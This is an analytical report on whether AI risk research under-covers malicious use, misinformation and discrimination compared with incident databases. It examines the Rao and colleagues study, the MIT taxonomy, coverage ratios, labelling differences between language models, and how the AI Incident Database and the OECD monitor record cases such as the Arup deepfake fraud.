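# Malicious use, misinformation and discrimination: why AI risk research covers them less than their share of real-world incidents

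## The claim and the terms it rests on

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) work from two kinds of record. Academics, governments and companies have published dozens of frameworks that list possible risks. Incident databases collect events, mostly from the news, in which an AI system had a part in hurting someone. The claim is that malicious use, misinformation and discrimination make up a larger share of the databases than of the frameworks. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found that malicious use makes up over 22% of recorded incidents but 17% of the risks that researchers list, while misinformation makes up 13% of incidents and 6% of listed risks. They urged researchers to focus more on both, and on discrimination, which together with toxic content makes up another 27% of incidents.

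A good deal hangs on the words. Depending on what one takes "research" to mean, the gap for discrimination can turn into a surplus.

### Risk, harm and incident

A risk is the chance of harm, and a harm is damage that has happened. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats risk as depending on how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be. In its example, the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant is greater if many people live nearby.

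An AI incident, in their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The definition covers four kinds of harm: injury to people's physical or mental health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of the laws that protect them, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Money lost to a scam counts as damage to property, while hate speech and false information count as violations of rights.

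Perset and Aranda state that "use" includes deliberate misuse, so an AI system can do exactly what its makers built it to do and still be at the centre of an incident, as when a fraudster uses voice-cloning software to impersonate somebody's son. The creators of the AI Incident Database (AIID), the best-known public catalogue, made the same choice when they named it. McGregor (2026) recalls in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that the project was a spreadsheet in 2018, and that "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" were poor names for it because they leave out intended harm. A database of AI failures would have included little fraud, and most of the gap for malicious use would not have been visible.

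The definitions differ on near misses. Perset and Aranda class them as AI hazards, a separate category for anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count them as incidents, so the AIID can include a case where a bank employee steps in just before a customer sends money to a scammer using a cloned voice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also includes near misses in its working definition, and reports that the field had no consensus definition as of July 2025.

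The AIID guide sets another boundary that particularly affects misinformation. A chatbot's wrong answer is usually not an incident if nobody relied on it, but a brief full of invented case law becomes one when a lawyer files it in court. Risk frameworks have a looser standard, since they can list "language models state falsehoods" as a risk without identifying a victim. The AIID's editors accept an incident only if somebody at least alleges that a particular falsehood did harm or nearly did.

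### The seven domains

To set worries beside damage one needs a common set of boxes, and Rao and colleagues took theirs from Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*. Slattery's team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), searched for published frameworks that classify AI risks, copied out each risk as its authors had presented it, and sorted the collection into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It has kept growing, to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

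Entries in the repository meet a looser definition of risk than the OECD's. Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk as, roughly, the possibility that something unfortunate will come of building or deploying AI. They mainly copied each risk's name, description and source, without any estimate of its probability or severity. A count of entries therefore shows how often framework writers thought a kind of harm worth naming, not how likely they thought it was.

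The table shows the domains as of the March 2025 version, when Slattery and colleagues had included 65 frameworks. The third column is each domain's share of the listed risks, and the fourth is the share of frameworks that mention the domain.

| Domain | What it covers | Share of listed risks | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment of groups, toxic content, systems that work worse for some groups | 15% | 70% |
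| Privacy and security | Leaked or inferred personal data, attacks on AI systems | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading output, loss of a shared sense of reality | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, fraud and targeted manipulation | 16% | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance on AI, loss of human agency | 7% | 49% |
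| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Concentrated power, worse jobs, weak governance, environmental damage | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable or opaque systems, dangerous capabilities, AI that pursues its own goals | 26% | 75% |

(Rao and colleagues used an earlier and smaller version of the repository, which probably accounts for their slightly higher figures for misinformation and malicious use.)

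Discrimination includes cases where a lender's software turns down a mortgage applicant because of race. Misinformation includes cases where a chatbot gives misleading information about a medicine and the person who asked takes the wrong dose. Malicious use, which many authors call misuse, means any deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as a scammer cloning a relative's voice to ask for money over the phone.

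### Labels that mislead

In the MIT taxonomy, Slattery and colleagues use "misinformation" only for falsehoods that arise by accident, as when a language model garbles a fact. They place disinformation, which is false content that someone spreads on purpose, under malicious actors and misuse, in a subdomain that also covers surveillance and censorship. A fake video of a politician, which people would ordinarily call misinformation, therefore usually counts as disinformation. The distinction depends on intent, which is often the hardest thing to establish about a false story. The same fabricated quotation could belong in either domain, depending on whether a chatbot invented it unprompted or a campaign worker asked for it.

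Whether disinformation counts as misinformation or as malicious use affects many incidents. The AI Incident Database publishes a tally of 988 incidents, sorted under the MIT taxonomy by an automatic classifier. It has 109 incidents under misinformation and 84 under disinformation, surveillance and influence, which is part of malicious use. Moving all 84 would raise the misinformation count to 193 and cut malicious use from 283 to 199. That is an upper bound, since some of the 84 concern surveillance rather than false content, but it shows how far a reader who takes "misinformation" in the ordinary sense could misjudge the numbers. The OECD's definition does not separate the two terms; Perset and Aranda mention "mis- and disinformation" together as one kind of intangible harm.

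The "discrimination" domain covers more than its name suggests. It includes both biased hiring tools and chatbots that produce hate speech, though the people who study these problems, and the remedies, may have little in common. Of the 219 incidents the AIID counts under discrimination and toxicity, only 115 are cases of unfair discrimination or misrepresentation. The rest involve toxic content or systems that perform worse for some groups. The risks listed in the repository divide in much the same way. Toxic content accounts for 8% of all risks, unfair discrimination for 6% and unequal performance for 1%, so more than half of the apparent attention to discrimination concerns offensive or dangerous output.

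The mix of incidents within the domain has also changed. In an earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, toxic content's share of the domain's incidents had grown since 2020, while unfair discrimination's share had shrunk. The domain's total could therefore stay steady while the people harmed and the kinds of harm change.

Some harms could fit more than one category. Slattery and colleagues classify sexual deepfakes of real people as malicious use, under fraud and targeted manipulation, but they classify pornographic or abusive material that a system shows to its users as toxic content. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) warn in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that each incident in their data gets a single domain even though many span several. A deepfake that smears a religious minority during an election is plausibly both toxic content and disinformation.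 The person or system classifying it has to choose one, and that choice changes both categories' shares.

### What "AI risk research" can mean

Rao and colleagues measured researchers' attention by the risks that published frameworks list. This is sensible because researchers use frameworks to set out the whole field, and regulators and companies can borrow from them. But the measure records categories, so one line about biased lending counts as much as one line about nerve agents, however many people work on either.

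This matters because Slattery and colleagues left out documents that cover only one kind of risk, as they wanted broad classifications. Their own example of an excluded document is one solely about types of unfair decision-making. A researcher who studies bias in credit scoring but has never written a general taxonomy of AI risks adds nothing to the count. The repository was not meant to be a census of research, so a risk's low share in it is weak evidence that little research on that risk exists.

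The shares also depend on how finely authors divide a subject. Nearly half of the 65 frameworks mention misinformation, yet it supplies only 4% of the entries. That is about two entries for each framework that mentions it, compared with seven or more for AI system safety. Part of misinformation's low share therefore comes from authors who covered it briefly, as one item, but split system failures into many. The percentages alone don't show whether those authors neglected misinformation or just grouped its risks together.

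Published papers are another measure, and perhaps what most people mean by "research". Counting papers captures the specialist work that the repository leaves out, but it is hard to decide which papers belong to AI risk research. A study of how deepfakes deceive voters, for example, might appear in a journal of political communication and never use that phrase. Rao and colleagues did not count papers, though they acknowledged a "strong body of work" on both misinformation and bias.

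AI developers also do a kind of risk research when they describe what their models might do wrong or test for it. Many of these descriptions appear in model cards, documents published with an AI model that describe its uses, limits and risks. Developers' coverage differs greatly from researchers'. Discrimination and toxicity make up over 44% of the risks developers describe, well above their 27% share of incidents. Malicious use makes up only 4%, which is much further below its share of incidents than in researchers' work. Misinformation makes up 10%, close to its share of incidents. What developers describe may not match what they test, since a company may run tests for fraud without reporting them in a model card.

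Whether research neglects these harms depends on what counts as research. For malicious use, frameworks and model cards at least support the same answer. For discrimination, the claim of neglect is false judging by developers' model cards, and anyone judging by the frameworks has to remember what the repository leaves out.

### The coverage ratio

A single number makes such comparisons easier to follow. The coverage ratio of a category is its share of research divided by its share of incidents:

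coverage ratio = share of research ÷ share of incidents

A category's coverage ratio is its share of the research divided by its share of the incidents. A category with 10% of the research and 20% of the incidents has a ratio of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the shares match, and a ratio above 1 means the category's share of research is larger than its share of incidents. The ratio doesn't measure how much research exists, so a category at 0.5 might have ten papers or ten thousand, and either number might be enough or too few.

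Research shares and incident shares each add up to 100%, so if one category has a larger share of the research than of the incidents, at least one other must have a smaller share. Unless the two shares match in every category, some category's ratio of research share to incident share will be below 1. A gap is therefore not surprising or scandalous in itself. The points that need explaining are which categories fall below 1, by how much, and whether they do so under more than one way of counting.

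Another problem with shares that must add up to 100% is that one can fall even when the count behind it stays the same. Suppose the invented category's 20% stands for 20 incidents out of 100. The next year, the category again has 20 incidents, but a wave of voice-cloning scams adds 100 incidents in other categories, bringing the total to 200. The category's share of incidents drops to 10% and its coverage ratio rises from 0.5 to 1, which closes the gap even though the category has no more papers and no fewer incidents.

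A category's share can fall even when its count doesn't, because another category has grown. In an earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025, mostly through fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. That left 43% of the 2025 incidents for every other kind of harm, compared with 65% across the full dataset. Incidents of discrimination could have held steady, or even risen, and still have lost share. The same applies to research. If the number of papers on AI systems that pursue their own goals doubles, the share of papers on discrimination falls, even if everyone who studies discrimination publishes as much as before.

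## The study that compared developers, researchers and incidents

The percentages behind the claim come from a single paper by Rao and colleagues at the University of Lausanne, Nokia Bell Labs and three other institutions. They released it in August 2025 and published it in the proceedings of that year's AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They mainly wanted to collect what AI developers write about the dangers of their models, which nobody had done on a large scale. The comparison with researchers and real incidents was a secondary aim.

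The study's counts support a narrower claim than the one it makes. Fraud makes up a much smaller share of the risks researchers list than of the incidents. For malicious use as a whole, the gap is small enough that a reasonable change in the counting method can remove it. Researchers also list relatively little about misinformation and unfair discrimination, while developers write about discrimination far more than its share of incidents would suggest.

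### Three lists, one set of categories

The developers' list came from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. In July 2024 Rao and colleagues downloaded the 461,181 model cards on the site and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14%, but in 52,983 of these the developer had left the template's request for risk details in place. Only 9,668 cards had substantive content. From those, the team extracted 37,401 mentions of risk with the help of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which rewrote each one as a short statement such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". On a sample of 50 cards, its output agreed with human annotators 90% of the time.

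To represent researchers, the team used the 967 risks then in the MIT AI Risk Repository. For real harms, they used the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of January 2025. The AIID's editors group news stories about the same event, so the 869 incidents cover 4,406 media reports.

People at MIT had already sorted the 967 risks into the seven domains. For the model cards and the incidents, Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the domain definitions and asked it to pick one domain for each item. They ran every item three times and kept an answer if it came up at least twice. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and a majority vote removes much of that noise, but it doesn't correct consistent errors. If GPT-4o tends to read any mention of misuse as malicious, it will probably do so on all three runs.

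Finally, Rao and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference between each pair of percentages. This is roughly the range of true differences that would be compatible with the data if the items were random samples. They used the Miettinen-Nurminen score method, which tests possible differences and keeps those consistent with the data. The usual method estimates the error from the observed percentages, which works badly when a percentage is close to zero, as several of the developers' are. The two methods give nearly the same answer for percentages around 20% and samples of this size.

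### Counts by domain

The table gives their counts for all seven domains. The last two columns are coverage ratios.

| Domain | Incidents (869) | Researchers' risks (967) | Developers' mentions (37,401) | Ratio, researchers | Ratio, developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 239 (27.5%) | 170 (17.6%) | 16,645 (44.5%) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 208 (23.9%) | 225 (23.3%) | 13,936 (37.3%) | 0.97 | 1.56 |
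| Malicious actors and misuse | 195 (22.4%) | 161 (16.6%) | 1,493 (4.0%) | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Misinformation | 112 (12.9%) | 56 (5.8%) | 3,826 (10.2%) | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Privacy and security | 71 (8.2%) | 112 (11.6%) | 1,079 (2.9%) | 1.42 | 0.35 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 31 (3.6%) | 175 (18.1%) | 195 (0.5%) | 5.07 | 0.15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 13 (1.5%) | 68 (7.0%) | 227 (0.6%) | 4.70 | 0.41 |

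Developers give discrimination more coverage than its share of incidents, so the claim that "AI experts" neglect it can apply only to researchers. Researchers' coverage falls short by almost 10 percentage points, their largest shortfall in any domain. In their results, though, Rao and colleagues name only malicious use and misinformation as blind spots. They add discrimination later, in their advice to researchers.

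The study's introduction also says that "the largest share of incidents" involves malicious use and misinformation. But those two domains together make up 35% of incidents, while discrimination and AI system safety, the two domains that developers write about most, make up 51%.

Researchers' extra attention goes mostly to socioeconomic harms and human-computer interaction, whose share of the repository is about five times their share of the incidents. Rao and colleagues defend this as forward-looking. Harms such as growing inequality build up slowly, are hard to trace to a cause, and seldom appear in the news as a single event involving one system.

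### A gap about fraud

The counts for subdomains show a considerably different pattern. The next table lists ten subdomains, with the coverage ratio for researchers in the last column.

| Subdomain | Incidents | Researchers | Developers | Ratio, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 14.7% | 4.6% | 2.4% | 0.31 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 6.8% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 0.87 |
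| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 0.9% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.4 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 13.8% | 6.4% | 24.2% | 0.46 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 7.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% | 1.16 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 5.9% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 0.26 |
| False or misleading information | 12.4% | 3.9% | 10.1% | 0.32 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 23.2% | 7.2% | 35.4% | 0.31 |
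| AI pursuing its own goals | 0.3% | 7.5% | 1.0% | 22 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 3.9 |

Fraud and manipulation account for 128 of the 195 malicious incidents but only 44 of the 161 malicious risks that researchers list. Without them, malicious use makes up 7.7% of all incidents and 12.1% of all listed risks. That difference comes largely from cyberattacks and weapons, which account for 48 listed risks but only 8 incidents. Disinformation and surveillance make up nearly equal shares of incidents and listed risks. The shortfall in research coverage of malicious use therefore comes from fraud and manipulation, a category that in this taxonomy also includes sexual deepfakes and cheating on schoolwork.

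Within discrimination, too, the shortfall is uneven. It comes from unfair treatment and from systems that work worse for some groups, while researchers list toxic content slightly more often than its share of incidents would suggest. The repository measures research on discrimination less reliably than research on any other risk, because it leaves out specialist work on fairness.

The widest gap in the table is for systems that fail at their job, which is not one of the three harms in the claim. These failures make up 23.2% of incidents and 7.2% of the researchers' list, a difference of 16 percentage points. The domain totals hide this gap because the same domain includes AI that pursues its own goals, with 73 listed risks and 3 incidents, and dangerous capabilities, with 42 listed risks and no incidents. Framework writers devote few entries to the ordinary harms that are common in the incident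 database, including malfunctions, so part of the pattern that Rao and colleagues found has little to do with malice or deception.

### Recounting without socioeconomic harms

Risks to do with jobs, inequality, concentrated power and the environment make up 18% of the researchers' list, which lowers the percentage for every other category, including malicious use. If incident databases can hardly record such harms, as Rao and colleagues suggest, it makes sense to compare the two lists without them. That removes 175 risks and 31 incidents, leaving 792 risks and 838 incidents.

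| | Gap in the full lists (points) | Gap without socioeconomic harms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 9.9 (6.1 to 13.7) | 7.1 (2.9 to 11.2) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 5.8 (2.2 to 9.4) | 2.9 (−1.1 to 6.9) |
| Misinformation | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.8) | 6.3 (3.4 to 9.2) |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation alone | 10.2 (7.5 to 12.9) | 9.7 (6.8 to 12.6) |

The gap is the share of incidents minus the share of listed risks. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published counts with a simple approximation. Malicious use becomes 20.3% of listed risks and 23.3% of incidents, a difference that sampling error could explain. The other gaps shrink slightly but remain clearly different from zero, and the gap for fraud barely changes.

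Rao and colleagues present the shortfall in malicious use as a blind spot. But if the shortfall comes and goes with the number of entries on carbon emissions and job losses, it is weak evidence of one. One could object that leaving out a domain is a way of choosing the answer. The objection has some merit, since researchers did decide to write those 175 entries and could have spent some of that time on scams instead.

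Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that each item is an independent draw. The risks in the repository come in clusters, with more than 20 from the average framework, and a framework that draws fine distinctions can add five entries on fraud alone. The incidents cluster too, since one gang using one deepfake tool can cause several.

### Human labels and machine labels

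People labelled the researchers' risks, and a machine labelled the incidents. Any systematic difference in how the machine and the people assign labels will therefore look like a difference between the research and the incidents.

Rao and colleagues tested for such habits by having GPT-4o label the repository too. It agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. Its errors were most common among items it had assigned to malicious use (32 risks), misinformation (26) and AI system safety (22). One framework, for example, described the danger of someone using an ideal system for a purpose its creators did not intend. The MIT team had filed this under system safety, but GPT-4o labeled it malicious use.

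The paper argues that many of these disagreements aren't really errors, because the categories overlap and either label would do. That is a fair defence of GPT-4o, and the human labels aren't a gold standard either, since Slattery and colleagues had one person code each risk, with discussion where it seemed necessary. But the comparison still requires the same borderline case to get the same label on both sides. If GPT-4o's labels had replaced the human ones, and it had moved nothing out of malicious use or misinformation, the researchers' share for malicious use would have risen from 16.6% to 20.0%, and for misinformation from 5.8% to 8.5%. These are upper limits, since GPT-4o presumably also missed some risks that people had put in those domains, but the increases are large compared with gaps of 5.8 and 7.1 points. The team checked all the labels in its catalogue of developers' risks by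 hand and found under 1% wrong, but the paper describes no such review for the incidents.

A second classification of the incidents gives some idea of how much the choice of labeller matters. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to label the AI Incident Database under the same MIT taxonomy. Its results were on the database's *MIT* page by the spring of 2025, when the database was only slightly larger than the version Rao and colleagues used. Claude labelled 157 incidents as malicious (GPT-4o had labelled 195), 200 as discrimination and toxicity (239), 92 as misinformation (112) and 270 as system failures (208).

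The page gives no total and leaves out the two smallest domains, so a fair comparison has to use shares of the other five. Malicious use is then 23.6% of incidents by GPT-4o's labels, above the researchers' share of 22.2%, but 19.9% by Claude's labels, below that share. Discrimination is nearly even, at 25.3% of incidents and 23.5% of listed risks. The gaps are larger for misinformation (11.7% of incidents and 7.7% of listed risks) and fraud (13.3% and 6.1%).

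Claude and GPT-4o disagree by about as much as the whole effect in two of the three domains, and there is no good reason to trust Claude's labels more. The published intervals allow only for sampling error, so they understate the uncertainty. Mylius does warn that the tool misclassifies some incidents and that readers should treat its patterns as illustrative.

The evidence for a gap in malicious use is stronger now than when Rao and colleagues published their study. By July 2026, malicious use made up 29% of incidents in the AI Incident Database's tally and fraud alone made up 20%, compared with 16% and 5% of the risks listed in the March 2025 edition of the repository. Leaving out socioeconomic harms and human-computer interaction narrows the difference in malicious use only to about 30% of incidents against 22% of listed risks. In a separate count by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, 329 of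 426 malicious incidents (77%) were fraud, scams or manipulation, compared with 66% in Rao and colleagues' data. Newer frameworks may have caught up since March 2025, and some of the rise in incidents may reflect what journalists find interesting.

### Counting frameworks instead of entries

The repository also shows how many frameworks mention each domain at all, however many entries they give it. When MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) announced the repository in 2024, 71% of the first 43 frameworks mentioned discrimination, 68% malicious use and 44% misinformation. The figures for the later edition are close to these.

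Discrimination and malicious use each appear in about seven in ten papers that map the risks of AI, not far below the 76% for the most covered domain. Of the three harms, only misinformation looks neglected.

These percentages don't add up to 100, so dividing them by incident shares would be meaningless. They are also a generous measure of coverage, because a framework counts the same whether it gives fraud half a sentence or a chapter. They can show whether people had considered a subject, and people had clearly considered discrimination and malicious use.

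Fraud again gets less coverage than other kinds of malicious use. In the larger March 2025 edition, Slattery and colleagues found fraud, scams and manipulation in 40% of 65 frameworks, compared with 51% for disinformation and surveillance and 57% for cyberattacks and weapons. Most frameworks therefore left out the kind of malicious use that appears most often in the incidents. Unfair discrimination has only 6% of the entries, but it was in 63% of the frameworks, which suggests that researchers don't overlook it.

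### Copied model cards

The developers' column may give too much weight to risks on widely copied cards. Risk sections appeared on 64,116 cards, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates of others. People who adapt an existing model often keep its card, including the warnings. Rao and colleagues removed the copies when they built their catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks, but for the comparison with researchers and incidents they used all 37,401 mentions, or about 13 for every distinct risk. A sentence about biased training data on a popular model's card could therefore count many times.

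The team justifies counting copied cards by saying that the other two sources also contain repeats, since one risk can appear in several papers and one harm in several news reports. This argument partly holds for the repository, but two authors who both list fraud have each decided to write about it, whereas a developer who copies a card may never have read the risk section. The argument fails for the AIID because the comparison used 869 incidents, not the 4,406 reports behind them. The team therefore merged repeated reports of the same incident but counted each copied card.

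The 44.5% for discrimination is therefore a much better measure of how often a visitor to Hugging Face would come across a warning about bias than of how many developers worry about it. The same caution applies to changes over time. Between 2022 and 2024, misinformation's share of developers' mentions fell by about two-thirds, while malicious use rose fourfold to 4%. Rao and colleagues connect the rise in malicious use with the spread of models that handle images and sound, but it could also have happened because people were copying different model cards.

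The subject matter also differs. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, and people mostly associate them with biased and false output. The AIID includes incidents that a language model developer had no reason to warn about, such as a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers, and an image search for chief executives in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll.

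Copying doesn't affect the comparison between researchers and incidents. It does make the developers' ratios rough, but the malicious-use ratio of 0.18 is so low that the copying would have to be very uneven to produce it. A company may also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about how its model could help a criminal.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, noting that most model cards mention no risks, that the repository covers only part of the academic literature, that media bias may affect the incident data, and that many developers are also researchers. For example, 15 of the 65 frameworks in the later edition of the repository had a corresponding author in industry, and the most common affiliation overall was Google DeepMind.

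### Is human behaviour too hard to foresee?

Rao and colleagues suggest that experts under-represent malicious use and misinformation, likely because these risks "depend on unpredictable human behavior", which is hard for researchers to anticipate and even harder for developers. They cite *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, a 2024 article by Velázquez and colleagues. Two of its four authors, Šćepanović and Quercia, also worked on the 2025 paper.

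According to Rao and colleagues' summary, Velázquez and colleagues sorted AIID incidents with a DeepMind taxonomy that separates harms arising from a model's technical features, from people's interaction with it, and from its wider effects on society. Most incidents came from human interaction. This finding shows where harm arises, but not whether anyone could have foreseen it. Insurers, for example, predict road accidents well enough to stay in business, even though most accidents result from how people drive.

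Velázquez and colleagues most often found harms to people's autonomy and integrity, unfair representation and toxic content, so it isn't clear that the 2024 article was mainly about malicious use. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), for which two of the authors coded 499 incidents by hand, found that malicious use was prevalent and pointed out the contrast. Some of the disagreement may come from the categories. The DeepMind taxonomy puts persuasion and manipulation under human autonomy, which could include incidents classified as malicious under the MIT taxonomy.

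Researchers had already identified fraud as a risk, which counts against this explanation. The DeepMind taxonomy, which Rao and colleagues used as their second set of categories, lists fraud as a subcategory of malicious use. Slattery and colleagues chose the taxonomy's 2022 version as the starting point for the MIT taxonomy, partly because it and its companion papers were among the most cited in their review. By March 2025, the 2022 version had 668 citations and a 2021 predecessor had 1,106. People who study AI risk had therefore been reading about AI-assisted fraud for years before scams dominated the incidents of 2025.

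Researchers didn't need to predict particular schemes to list risks of fraud, because entries in risk frameworks are rarely that specific. A defender of the explanation could object that naming a category is easier than predicting a scheme, since somebody who wrote "fraud" in 2022 had not foreseen that scammers would use deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. But researchers listed 48 risks of cyberattacks and weapons without knowing who would attack whom, and they could have listed as many for fraud.

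Across the subdomains, how much a harm depends on human behaviour is a poor predictor of how well researchers cover it. Cyberattacks depend on the decisions of hostile people just as much as fraud does, so if unpredictable behaviour kept researchers from listing risks, cyberattacks and weapons should have a low coverage ratio, but theirs is 5.4. Overreliance on AI also depends on how people behave, and researchers list it at almost four times its incident share. Technical failure depends on human behaviour far less, yet its ratio is 0.31, the same as fraud. Unequal performance across groups, which a laboratory can measure before anyone outside has used the system, has an even lower ratio of 0.26.

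The repository's labels for causes also suggest that researchers had little trouble imagining what people might do. Slattery and colleagues recorded whether each framework presented a risk as the result of a human's decision or an AI system's, and humans were the cause in 39% of risks. In the AIID's tally of July 2026, the automatic classifier named a human as the main cause in 281 of 988 incidents, or 28%. If researchers had trouble imagining what people might do, the human share would probably be lower among risks than among incidents. The exact difference means little, because different labellers produced the two figures and "human" causes include a developer's poor choice of training data.

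Misinformation fits the explanation no better. Of its 112 incidents, 108 concern false or misleading information, such as a model's invented facts. People have to believe the output before it does harm, so human behaviour plays some part, but it is easy to predict that some people will believe confidently worded output. If the explanation were right, developers should have found this harder to predict than researchers did, yet they mention misinformation nearly twice as often.

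Rao and colleagues briefly offer a second explanation, which seems more promising. They quote a developer's warning that a video model "outputs realistic faces" and a researcher's more detailed entry about fake people who look real enough for Facebook or Tinder. They say that each could lead to many different misuses, and that this probably explains the gap between listed risks and actual harms. One line in a framework can correspond to hundreds of incidents. Even a writer who expected an epidemic of voice-cloning scams would need only one entry for them. Weapons are easier to divide into several entries, since biological, chemical and nuclear weapons each seem to deserve one.

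On this account, fraud has a low ratio because it is a single idea that criminals carry out repeatedly. The same reasoning applies to plain malfunction, which is also easy to name once and happens all the time. The explanation from human behaviour can't explain malfunction. The reasoning also implies that a count of entries can't show whether researchers do enough work on fraud.

What researchers should do depends on which explanation is right. Rao and colleagues recommend closer work with social scientists and human-computer interaction specialists to anticipate new threats and design protections against them. Anticipation would come first if researchers had failed to imagine fraud, but they had already named it, so they probably have more to gain from finding out which protections work. For example, they could test whether a bank's warning stops a customer from paying a scammer who uses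 a cloned voice.

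## What press-based incident databases record

Every incident share quoted so far is based on public documents, usually news stories, that somebody found and filed. The AIID is one of three large collections of this kind, along with the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three are good evidence of which harms reach the press but weaker evidence of which harms are common. This limitation affects fraud, misinformation and discrimination differently.

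### How a news story becomes an incident

Anyone can send the AIID a link through a public web form. An editor files the source as a "report" and looks for an existing incident that it belongs to. If there isn't one, Atherton and McGregor have editors ask whether the source describes a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the harm probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without that system, whether anyone suffered harm or nearly did, and whether the evidence is good enough to write the event up without speculating. An allegation is enough, since the editors don't try to establish whether it is true.

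The first question excludes a lot of evidence on discrimination. Suppose a study shows that lending software approves fewer Black applicants than white ones, but doesn't identify particular decisions. Under the guide, editors file it as an "issue", a category for hazards and concerns without a qualifying event, so it isn't counted as an incident.

Editors normally add follow-up stories, lawsuits and regulators' findings to the original record. They can treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but may also use their judgement to create separate entries for episodes that readers would want to find separately. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some kinds of incident are structurally ambiguous, and that editors can't avoid uncertainty about causes and severity.

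A few people collect most of the reports in the AIID. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the database's 962 incidents and 4,743 reports as of March 2025 and found that a handful of submitters had sent in hundreds of reports each, while most had sent one. The most prolific were current or former editors. One of them told the researchers that the search for articles on an incident stops when new ones add nothing interesting or when time runs out. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) had expected the number of reports to indicate public interest in an incident, but Richards and colleagues concluded that it doesn't, because it depends so much on one person's effort.

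The early collection was even more haphazard. According to the AI Incident Database, a research assistant searched Google for keywords from an initial set of links and read the promising results on the first three pages. According to the same account, users should treat the collection as representative only of "public incidents".

AIAAIC also accepts submissions from the public, which its editors review. Its definition of an incident, as quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, requires a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". A hiring tool that has marked down older applicants for five years without public notice would probably not meet that definition until someone sued.

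The OECD uses software to do the equivalent work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure in use since November 2024. The system retrieves events tagged with AI-related concepts from Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, and language models use a summary of each event to classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The OECD is applying the same method to older entries. This method can cover much more news than volunteers can, but no editor checks whether an event is already in the database.

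### A fraud and a hiring lawsuit

On 29 January 2024, Hong Kong police received a report that an employee of a multinational firm had sent HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to scammers in 15 transfers. The employee had been on a video call with what looked like senior colleagues. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) published the police account a week later. By May, when Fortune (2024) covered the case, the victim had been identified as the design firm Arup.

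The AI Incident Database records the Arup fraud as a single incident with 30 reports. The record gives the date as 2 February, four days after the police heard about it, and names no developer, since nobody has said which tools the scammers used. According to an editor's note, even articles that mention the case only in passing belong in the archive, because journalists now use it as shorthand for the dangers of deepfakes. One of the 30 is CFO Dive's *Deepfake scams escalate, hitting 53% of businesses* (2024), which covers scams targeting businesses in the United States and Britain. The article added a report to the Arup incident but no new incidents for the companies that make up the 53%.

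The OECD's monitor has at least three entries that include the same fraud. OECD's *AI Deepfake CFO Scam Nets HK$200 Million* (2024) appeared in February. The fraud appeared again in April in a round-up, OECD's *AI Deepfakes Cause Financial Fraud, Misinformation, and Exploitation Globally* (2024), and in May as the main example in OECD's *Deepfake video call leads to $25M fraud* (2024). The machine-written rationale for the February entry refers to the circulation of "non-consensual deepfake images", which is a poor description of a HK$200 million theft.

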